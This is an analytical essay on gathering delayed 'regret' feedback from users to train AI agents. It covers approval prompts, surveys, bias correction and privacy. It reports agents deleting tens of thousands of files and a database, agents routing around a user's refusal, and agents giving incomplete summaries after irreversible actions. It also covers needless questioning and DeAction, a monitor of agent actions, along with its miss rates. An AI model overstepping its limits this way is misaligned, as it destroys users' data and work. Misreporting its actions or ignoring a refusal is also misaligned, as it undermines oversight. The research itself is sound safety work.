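In September 2026, a developer described losing tens of thousands of files to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had asked the agent to copy some files, then repair and test the copies without changing the originals. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

The last job involved rebuilding a test area, which contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the developer's working files. While clearing the area, the agent followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the working environment. The agent also destroyed the saved copies in Git, a system that stores earlier versions of code, so Git could not restore thousands of the lost files even though it still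 listed them. The agent then reported what it had done.

This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the deletion as alleged. The account is still detailed enough to ask which training target would have led an agent to flag the deletion beforehand.

The deletion went against the developer's stated preference, which was to leave the originals alone. The agent failed because it didn't recognise that the folders led outside the test area. A regret model missing the same information would have treated the deletion as a routine clean-up and predicted little regret. With information about where the pointers led, the model's forecast would only have confirmed the instruction. Predicted regret could have helped if the model had been trained on earlier labels showing that bulk deletions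 involving pointers sometimes go badly wrong. The agent could then have listed the files before deleting them, and a list more than seven times longer than expected would have been a clear warning.

Before the loss, immediate satisfaction ratings wouldn't have helped, because ten successful repairs would probably have earned good ratings. After it, an immediate rating would have been as informative as a regret label, since the agent reported the loss at once. Delayed labels matter more when users don't discover the damage right away.

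Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes a simpler case, in which an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes. A system that checked only for explicit prohibitions might have allowed this, because a request to renumber pages doesn't mention deleting anything. A sensible reading of the request would have ruled out the deletion, and so would a forecast of the user's regret.

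In both cases, the user's wishes were easy to guess, and the hard part was controlling the agent. Incidents like these make the news because the losses are large and obvious, so they are a poor guide to smaller regrets, such as regret over an email's tone, where the user's wishes are harder to guess.

### Checking actions before they happen

An agent can finish a destructive action before anyone has time to intervene, so any useful check has to come before the action. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent working through the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds.

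Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, built such a check for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call an action *aligned* if it serves the user's instruction and not someone else's, has no unauthorised or unwanted effects, and can reasonably count as a step towards finishing the task. The action doesn't have to be the best step, or even succeed.

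Their tool, DeAction, reviews each action the agent proposes. A quick check approves those that obviously fit the task. For the rest, a language model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts its effects and compares them with the user's goal. If the action doesn't fit, DeAction sends the agent an explanation of the problem, and the agent proposes an alternative.

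The researchers tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled, 1,000 of them misaligned. The most accurate version caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. For two earlier methods running on the same language model, only 61.3% and 56.0% of the flagged actions were misaligned.

In a separate breakdown by type of problem, DeAction caught 90% of actions that followed an attacker's instructions, 74% of harmful mistakes that the agent made unprompted, and 68% of harmless but irrelevant actions. The file deletions are most like the harmful mistakes, and DeAction missed about a quarter of those. Some of DeAction's errors came from failing to predict an action's effects, which the agent in the Claude Code case also failed to do.

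The researchers then ran DeAction with three working agents. It cut the attackers' success rate from 32–60% to 2–6%. On ordinary tasks, two agents succeeded about as often as they had without it, and the third's success rate rose from 26.0% to 30.7%. The checks took about 7 seconds of an average 28-second step.

Misaligned actions made up 44% of the labelled set, which is surely far more than in normal use. The published figures imply that DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of the aligned actions. If only 1 action in 100 were misaligned, DeAction would catch about 8 of the 10 misaligned actions in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 68 others. DeAction sends its objections to the agent; this many false alarms would be intolerable if each one interrupted the user. In the live tests, the agents revised 78% of flagged actions into ones that DeAction accepted, without a person's help, so a false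 alarm usually means a short delay.

DeAction isn't a regret model, though, because the people who labelled the actions judged whether each one fitted the instruction and weren't affected by the results. The email to the professor would probably pass, because the student had asked the agent to send it. Predicted regret could add the most in cases like this, where the user has authorised an action but would object after seeing the details.

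### Approval fatigue

Asking the user to confirm may not always help in these cases, because people who use agents every day often approve actions without looking closely. In Pochampally and colleagues' closing survey, though, 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents. Although 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 36% for access to the internet and outside services, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Even among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference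 that could easily be due to chance.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Most of this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

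These figures come from developers' own reports, and the sample wasn't representative. They also don't show how many of the approvals were mistakes, since skipping a careful review of a harmless action is reasonable. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands without a close look. Wu and colleagues suggest that such comparisons give people something concrete to check, which a preview of an email would also do.

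In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied the behavior, rather than the self-reports, of people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. As reviewers gained experience, the proportion of submissions they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while they put less effort into their comments. Over the same period, their approval of code by human authors fell, and the typical size of the agents' submissions stayed the same. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. Some of the increase may also come from reviewers learning when to trust the agents. Projects can usually reverse bad code changes, so reviewers might take more care over irreversible actions.

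Even attentive users can't make a good decision if the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some people choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt before the 48,000-file deletion might have looked like a request to clear out a test folder, giving the developer little reason to refuse.

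*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to let an agent act, argues that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. It proposes that approval prompts tell users whether they could recover from an action, and add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if recovery would be difficult.

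Another solution is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that it cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a *sandbox*, an area that limits what the agent can reach. A correctly configured sandbox should also have stopped the agent from deleting the developer's originals. But it can't make an email or a purchase safe, because both have to affect the outside world to be useful.

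An agent needs a way to choose which of these actions to show the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that only *risk-adaptive screening*, which varies the checks with the risk of each action, promises both few prompts and high security. As of May 2026, no product used it. Predicted regret could serve as the measure of risk, since unread prompts are worthless and the rule for deciding whether to act, ask or wait favours asking only when the answer is worth the interruption.

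Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a session and the user would regret two of them. If the agent asks about all 300 and the user reads one prompt in ten, the user will catch an average of 0.2 regrettable actions. A regret model with DeAction's error rates would ask about 22 actions, including an average of 1.5 of the two regrettable ones. If the user read half of these prompts, they would catch nearly 0.8 regrettable actions, about four times as many, with 7% of the interruptions. The reading rates are invented, and regret may be harder to predict than misalignment, but the example shows how asking less often could protect users better.

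The agent also has to interpret a refusal correctly. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. This is helpful if the user objected only to the method, such as reading a private file, and the agent can finish the task another way. But if a user refuses to let the agent email an apology to a friend, the agent shouldn't send the apology through a messaging app instead. A prompt asking whether the user rejects the method or the whole action would prevent this and make the refusal more useful for training.

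## How to collect regret labels

When a user refuses an agent's request for permission, the developer gets a label before the agent has done any harm. Regret about a finished action is harder to record, because the user may not have noticed the action, may not know its consequences yet, or may never mention them. The table compares five sources of labels.

| Source | What the developer records | When | Cost | Main error |
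|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed survey | Answers about a past action | Days to years later | Payments and a long wait | Memories fade, and people who answer differ from those who don't |
| End-of-day review | Ratings of actions in a log | The same evening | A few minutes of each user's day | Later consequences are missing |
| Behaviour | Returns, cancellations, undos, apologies | Whenever the user reacts | Almost nothing | People do these things for other reasons |
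| Later conversations | Remarks such as "I wish you hadn't sent that" | Whenever the user comes back | Running a model over private conversations | Users with regrets may say nothing |
| Simulated outcomes | Judgments by people or models | Before the action or soon after | Computing time and raters' pay | The simulation omits whatever nobody foresaw |

### Surveys and end-of-day reviews

A delayed survey can capture consequences that take months to appear, if people answer it. In *An Educator-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent for Scaffolded Feedback in Conceptual Database Design* (2026), 31 of the 63 students in a class answered an optional survey about a teaching agent. They received it a week after their homework was due, when they already had their grades. A company's customers have less reason to help than students do, so most developers should expect a lower response rate.

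Surveys also depend on memory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure in how the agent handled the task, and the answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure that the researchers had found in Reddit posts. Each participant then read scenarios showing five of the kinds. Each of the 23 kinds had happened to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

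One free answer per person was bound to cover less than five scenarios would. But the two methods also disagreed about which failures were common, with a correlation of almost zero. This is another reason to show the user a particular action instead of asking a general question.

An end-of-day review does this with a log. In the phone study, Guo and colleagues sampled sessions so that they could ask about the whole day without asking constantly. After each sampled session, the chance of sampling another rose from zero at ten minutes to 100% at two hours. The 17 participants each received $200, which also covered two interviews. They rated 3,946 app sessions in total, so each label cost about 86 cents.

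The log should come from the software that runs the agent, because the agent's own account may leave out important facts. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests where the records contained something the user might want to know first, such as a second match for an item to cancel. Of the 12 agents that went ahead in one condition, 11 told the user about it in at most half of the runs where they went ahead. One agent mentioned the second match in 63% of its runs, but only after making an irreversible cancellation. A user who reads only the agent's summary may not know there is anything to regret. Mittal and colleagues suggest showing users screenshots or short replays of what the agent did. Their participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice.

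### Behaviour and conversations

Returns, cancellations and undos are easy to record and can't be distorted by asking users about regret, but their meaning is less certain. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of its coding agent by apparent cause. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone. A developer who counted every interruption as regret would include many satisfied users. Experienced users also interrupted more often than new ones, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, probably because they let the agent run without approving each step and intervened only when necessary.

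Even a clear reversal can be a weak sign of regret. One participant in Mittal and colleagues' study threw away an agent's changes and redid the work, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

When an action can't be undone, developers can look for attempts to repair the damage, such as a second email apologising for the first, a search for a backup, or a new ticket for the same journey. These don't always indicate regret, since someone may buy a new ticket because their meeting moved.

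Users sometimes express regret in a later conversation, and a model can search for these remarks. As in *Who's in Charge?*, it should count only those that tie the regret to the AI. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also checked whether negative remarks might come from a badly written request or the model's refusal to help before attributing them to a poor answer. But an agent's developer should keep complaints about refusals, because they are some of the few labels for inaction that users give unprompted.

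Some complaints apply only to the person who made them. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a model to decide whether criticisms from real conversations would apply to anyone making the same request. The model judged that 47.9% of them would. In a typical rejected case, a user asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned that it should be vegan. An agent can use such a remark to learn about that user, but shouldn't apply it to everyone.

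### Simulated outcomes

Simulation, as in the hindsight training of shopping chatbots, produces labels within minutes and lets raters see several possible outcomes of one action. However, raters can judge only what the simulation contains. For example, if a teammate is sensitive about a missed deadline, but the simulator has no information about this and the rater doesn't know it either, simulating more emails won't reveal it.

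Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a related problem: a model acting as judge can fail to recognize a correction that user feedback made possible. They planted errors in good answers and had models try to repair them, with and without a user's feedback. For the cases where only the repair made with feedback had worked, they asked a strong model which of the two answers was better. The judge preferred the corrected answer only 54.6% of the time when a large model had written the repairs, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. For a smaller model's repairs, it preferred the corrected answer 80.9% of the time. The judge did worse on real conversations, but that result is less certain because the automatic check of which repairs had worked agreed poorly with a human's.

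The difficult cases were the ones a capable model couldn't fix without being told the problem. An agent and a simulated judge built on similar models could therefore miss the same regrets, so developers need some labels from real users to check the judge.

Human judges of simulated outcomes may also misjudge failures they haven't experienced. In Mittal and colleagues' study, people who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who hadn't experienced it but found it plausible. Those who had experienced it may have learned that the damage was manageable. Or the people whom such failures hurt most may have stopped using agents, which would have kept them out of a study of frequent users.

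### Rare regrets and missing answers

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions and users regret 1% of them, or 1,000. If the developer asks users about every action and 5% of them answer, it collects about 50 regret labels, which is very few to divide among emails, purchases, bookings and deletions.

The labels also give the wrong regret rate if users with regrets are more or less likely to answer than users without them. In every row of the table, 5% of users without regrets answer.

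| Share of users with regrets who answer | Regret labels | All answers | Observed rate of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 | 4,975 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 5,000 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 5,050 | 2.0% |

Real differences in response rates may be much larger. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that users often rate less than a few percent of their interactions with deployed language models, and that dissatisfied users are over-represented. In one system it cites, the estimated share of good answers was 34% based on the ratings and 83% after correction. If 30% of users with regrets answered and only 1% of the others did, a true regret rate of 1% would appear to be 23%.

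More data from the same form won't fix this. A hundred regret labels among 5,050 answers could mean that users regret 1% of actions and answer twice as often when they do, or that they regret 2% and are equally likely to answer either way. Morandi and Viswanathan found the same ambiguity when they simulated biased feedback on a public set of AI answers, using GPT-4's scores as the true ratings. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical corrections without outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points, while a correction that used rough information about them was off by 4 to 13.

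They suggest estimating response rates partly from how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. But that ratio also depends on how good the AI's answers are, so it can't fully separate the two explanations. A safer method is to follow up with a random sample of the users who didn't respond. In the 10% row of the table, 900 of the 94,950 silent users have regrets. If the developer paid 2,000 of them to respond, and nearly all did, about 19 would report regret. Combining these responses with the original ones gives an overall rate of about 1%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points. At the phone study's 86 cents per label, the follow-up would cost about $1,700.

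Irreversible actions need special treatment because they are rare. Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be higher for personal assistants. But at 0.8%, the 100,000 actions in the example would include 800 irreversible ones. If users regretted 1% of those and 5% of those users answered, the developer would expect less than one label.

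A better plan is to ask about every irreversible action and a random sample of the rest, then give the sampled answers more weight when estimating the overall rate. If the survey covered one reversible action in 20, each answer about a reversible action would count 20 times. Weighting doesn't add information, though, and even if all 800 users answered, the developer would have only eight regrets. For rare and serious actions, the developer may need to pool labels over many months or from several companies.

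### When to ask

Users need time to learn the consequences before developers ask about regret, but if developers wait too long, users may have forgotten the alternatives or come to accept the result. There may be no ideal time to ask, since the students who couldn't exchange their posters had begun to like them more within fifteen minutes.

It is better to tie the question to an event than to a fixed number of days. The students in the homework survey answered after getting their grades, so they knew how their work had turned out. A developer could ask about an email after the reply arrives and about a laptop after a week's use. The table gives one possible schedule.

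| Action | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | That evening | After a reply, or after a week | Three months later |
| Buying a product | On delivery | Before the return period ends | Six months later |
| Buying a ticket | Before the trip | After the trip or its cancellation | – |
| Deleting files | The next day | Three months later | One year later, then yearly for a small sample |

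Unlike a single late question, repeated questions show how well early labels predict later ones. Suppose 1,000 users answer after a day and again after a year. Thirty report regret after a day, and 18 of them still do after a year. Of the other 970, 12 have come to regret the action. The overall rate is 3% both times, but 12 of the 30 people who report regret after a year are new. A user who reports regret after a day therefore has a 60% chance of reporting it after a year, compared with about 1.2% for a user who doesn't. The developer can train on these probabilities instead of waiting a year for every label, and update them as late answers arrive.

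How a regret changes over time can also help explain it. Regret that appears only after a reply arrives probably comes from new information. If regret fades after a month even though nothing was repaired, the user may have adapted to the loss, and the earlier answer may measure the harm better. For missed opportunities, the later answer may be more informative, because regret about inaction tends to last.

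Asking users repeatedly can change their answers. A user who reported regret in the first week may report it again to be consistent, or may start to worry about something they had forgotten. To measure this effect, the developer can ask a random group of users only the last question and compare their answers with everyone else's.

It also helps to ask the same person about several actions. In the social media study by Ahmed and colleagues, only about 20% of the variation in regret was between people, so it is hard to tell from one rating whether someone generally gives high regret scores. If agents' users vary to the same degree, a single rating would measure that tendency with a reliability of 0.20, where 1 means no random error, while the average of ten ratings would have a reliability of about 0.71. With several ratings from each person, the developer could tell a serious regret from a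 habit of giving high scores.

### What to ask

The five-item Decision Regret Scale is too long to repeat for every action, and its statement about harm mixes the quality of the decision with its result. A few short questions about a specific action would be more useful.

| Purpose | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Find out whether there is a regret | "The agent sent this email on Tuesday. Are you content with that, or do you wish it had done something different? If so, what?" |
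| Record the outcome | "How well did things turn out?" |
| Judge the decision | "When the agent bought this ticket, your trip had an 80% chance of going ahead. Knowing only that, which ticket should it have bought?" |
| Judge the content | "If the agent had shown you this draft, would you have sent it as it was, changed it or not sent it?" |
| Judge the agent's authority | "Whatever you think of the email, should the agent have checked with you before sending it?" |
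| Judge a question | "The agent asked you before booking. Was that useful, or should it have gone ahead?" |
| Judge a refusal or delay | "The agent did not accept this invitation, and the event has now passed. Are you content with that, or do you wish it had accepted?" |

Psychologists distinguish *process regret*, about how someone made a decision, from *outcome regret*, about its result. Guo and colleagues asked a single question that deliberately allowed for both, which suited a broad study of phone use. An agent's developer needs to separate them, because only process regret is a reliable reason to change how the agent decides.

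Wording alone probably won't remove the effect of luck. Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether most people in the patient's situation would have gone ahead with the operation. Participants who had read that the operation succeeded answered differently from those who had read that it failed, even though this seems a neutral way to ask about a decision.

Developers can measure the remaining bias by comparing lucky and unlucky users. Suppose 100 users had the same 80% chance of travelling. The 80 who travelled give the agent's choice of ticket an average of 4.2 out of 5, and the 20 who didn't give it 3.1. The decision was the same, so the gap of 1.1 comes from the outcome. All 100 bookings should receive the same training label, such as the overall average of 3.98. When no such group exists, developers could ask users to judge the decision before they know the result, or show other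 people the record without the result. Outsiders are less affected by the outcome, but they know less about what the user wanted.

The questions about content and authority need separate answers because they call for different training. If a user would have sent the draft unchanged but wanted to see it first, the agent should learn to ask. If the user would have removed a sentence, the agent should also learn to write differently. Pochampally and colleagues could describe delegation regret only because they had recorded success and the wish for approval on separate scales.

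Developers need to ask users about refusals and delays, because otherwise an agent could avoid every regret label by doing nothing. Spontaneous complaints won't supply enough of these labels. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues classified, users described 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking, but only 81 of an agent asking when it should have carried on. Their survey participants also rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at an average of 1.93 out of 5. A small annoyance that happens twenty times a day can still outweigh a rare mistake, so developers need to record how often these cases happen as well as how serious each one is.

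The log has to include every request the agent declined, every question it asked, every delay, and every option it found but didn't mention. The developer should sample these as often as comparable actions. Users also need to see what happened as a result, for example "The agent waited for your answer, and the fare rose from $300 to $450." Otherwise, they might blame the airline for the loss.

### What would have happened otherwise

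A user who reports regret has seen the result of one action and is imagining the result of the other. On low-stakes tasks, a developer can learn about the alternative by randomly varying what the agent does. For example, when a message mentions a meeting, the agent could add the meeting to the calendar for a random half of users and ask the other half first.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the group that the agent asks, 50 change the entry or refuse it. In the other group, 30 later report regret. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so about 50 people in the second group would probably have objected if asked. Comparing the groups shows that the regret labels missed about 20 people, which a survey of the second group alone could not have shown. These people either didn't notice the entry or didn't mind it enough to object afterwards.

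The experiment can also show which policy is better. If answering a question takes one minute, asking everyone takes 1,000 minutes. If each of the 50 unwanted entries takes ten minutes to sort out, adding them all without asking takes 500. The agent should therefore go ahead unless the chance of an objection is above 10%. If 20% of users object to weekend meetings, it might be right to ask about those. But the experiment estimates averages for groups and can't show how things would have gone for a particular person.

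Randomly assigning the agent to act or ask first would be wrong for a permanent deletion or a resignation letter. Some users would suffer a serious loss only because they were assigned to the group where the agent acted, when it could easily have asked. Users don't accept that risk by agreeing to a general research policy, and people who receive a harsh email from the agent haven't agreed to take part at all.

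Developers have several safer substitutes. The agent can privately record what it would have done, then ask every user and compare their answers with its plan. Developers can also randomise which details the preview highlights, as long as nothing happens without approval. If an existing rule makes the agent ask about purchases over $50, developers can compare purchases of $49 and $51, provided that sellers don't set prices just below the limit. None of these methods shows what happens after the agent makes a serious mistake, so developers would still have to learn from accidents and simulations. Liang and colleagues used simulation partly because exposing real people to real consequences raises ethical problems.

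For some planning tasks, a program can calculate the missing comparison exactly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) takes two versions of a task that differ in one hidden fact, and searches for the plan that works in both with the smallest worst-case loss. That loss is the regret label for not knowing the fact. In the ticket example, the hidden fact is whether the trip will go ahead, the plan is the flexible ticket, and the worst-case loss is $120. If no plan works in both versions, the label is 1, the maximum.

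The tasks also include irrelevant facts with a label of zero, which can help identify agents that ask about everything. But a zero applies only while the other facts stay the same. For example, whether a hotel has parking doesn't matter until the user decides to drive. These labels are calculated regret, so they are accurate only if someone specified the user's goals correctly.

### From reversible to irreversible actions

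There is little evidence that regret forecasts trained on reversible actions would apply to irreversible ones, though developers will be tempted to train only on reversible actions because those are the only ones they can experiment with freely. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, the score for how much students wanted the agent to ask before sending the email was 4.65 out of 5. A model trained only on the study's other four tasks might have predicted about 2.6.

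Pochampally and colleagues recommend an experiment to find out how much of that gap comes from irreversibility. It would vary reversibility and visibility to other people separately while keeping the stakes constant. For example, an agent might post a trivial note privately or to a colleague, and the user might have an hour to withdraw it or no chance to do so. If regret rises steadily as the note becomes harder to withdraw, a developer would have some basis for extending the forecasts to permanent actions.

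The error could also go the other way. People who can still reverse a choice tend to keep looking for faults in it, so reversible purchases might attract more complaints than permanent ones of the same quality. A developer needs at least some labels from real irreversible actions to tell which effect is larger. Until those labels exist, a forecast trained on reversible tasks should be allowed to make the agent ask more often before an irreversible step, but not less often.

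### Checking the forecasts

A model's forecasts are *calibrated* if users regret about 5% of the actions it gives a 5% chance of regret, and the same holds for other percentages. To check this, a developer groups actions with similar forecasts and compares each group's forecasts with the labels that arrive later. If 2,000 actions have forecasts near 5%, users should regret about 100 of them. If they regret only 40, the forecasts are too high and the agent will interrupt people too often.

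Checking low forecasts requires large samples. A thousand actions with a forecast of 1% should lead to about 10 regrets, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. The developer should also check emails, purchases and deletions separately, because a model can be accurate overall while underestimating regret about deletions and overestimating it about emails. The same applies to different delays and groups of users.

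A calibration check can miss bias in the labels. If users with regrets answer twice as often as others, a model trained on their answers will predict a rate of 2% and match the 2% in the next batch of answers, even though the true rate is 1%. Developers should therefore test calibration on the random follow-up sample. Once the agent starts to ask before every action for which it forecasts a high chance of regret, it also stops learning what would have happened if it had gone ahead. On low-stakes tasks, it can occasionally act without asking so that its forecasts can still be corrected.

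### Privacy and consent

Regret labels can be unusually personal because they may concern a breakup, an illness or a job. The logs behind them also contain other people's messages. Guo and colleagues interviewed 20 people for the phone study, and one of them withdrew over privacy. It is fair to let users withhold sessions, as that study did, but a developer should at least record how many they withheld.

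*Who's in Charge?* used language models to read the conversations, which protects privacy well enough for estimating how common a regret is. Training a model to forecast regret about a particular email requires more detail and therefore clearer permission.

Companies often explain poorly what user feedback is for. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features. Common problems included hard-to-find forms, unclear terms and little attention to what users would gain. The paper cites Google's design guidance, which recommends telling users what a company collects, when and why, and how it could benefit them.

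Users should be able to use the agent without agreeing to answer surveys, share logs, allow training on their answers or take part in experiments, and should be able to decide on each of these separately. They should also be able to change or withdraw an answer they gave while angry. The developer should keep labels away from any system that could use them to work out which users rarely complain.

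To ask a user next year whether they regret deleting some photos, the developer needs a record of what the agent deleted, which creates a privacy problem. Keeping copies would defeat the user's request, and if the photos were of an old relationship, a question that mentions it could be distressing. A brief description such as "412 photos from one folder" would be enough, and the developer should keep it only with the user's agreement. If the user doesn't agree, the developer should do without the label.
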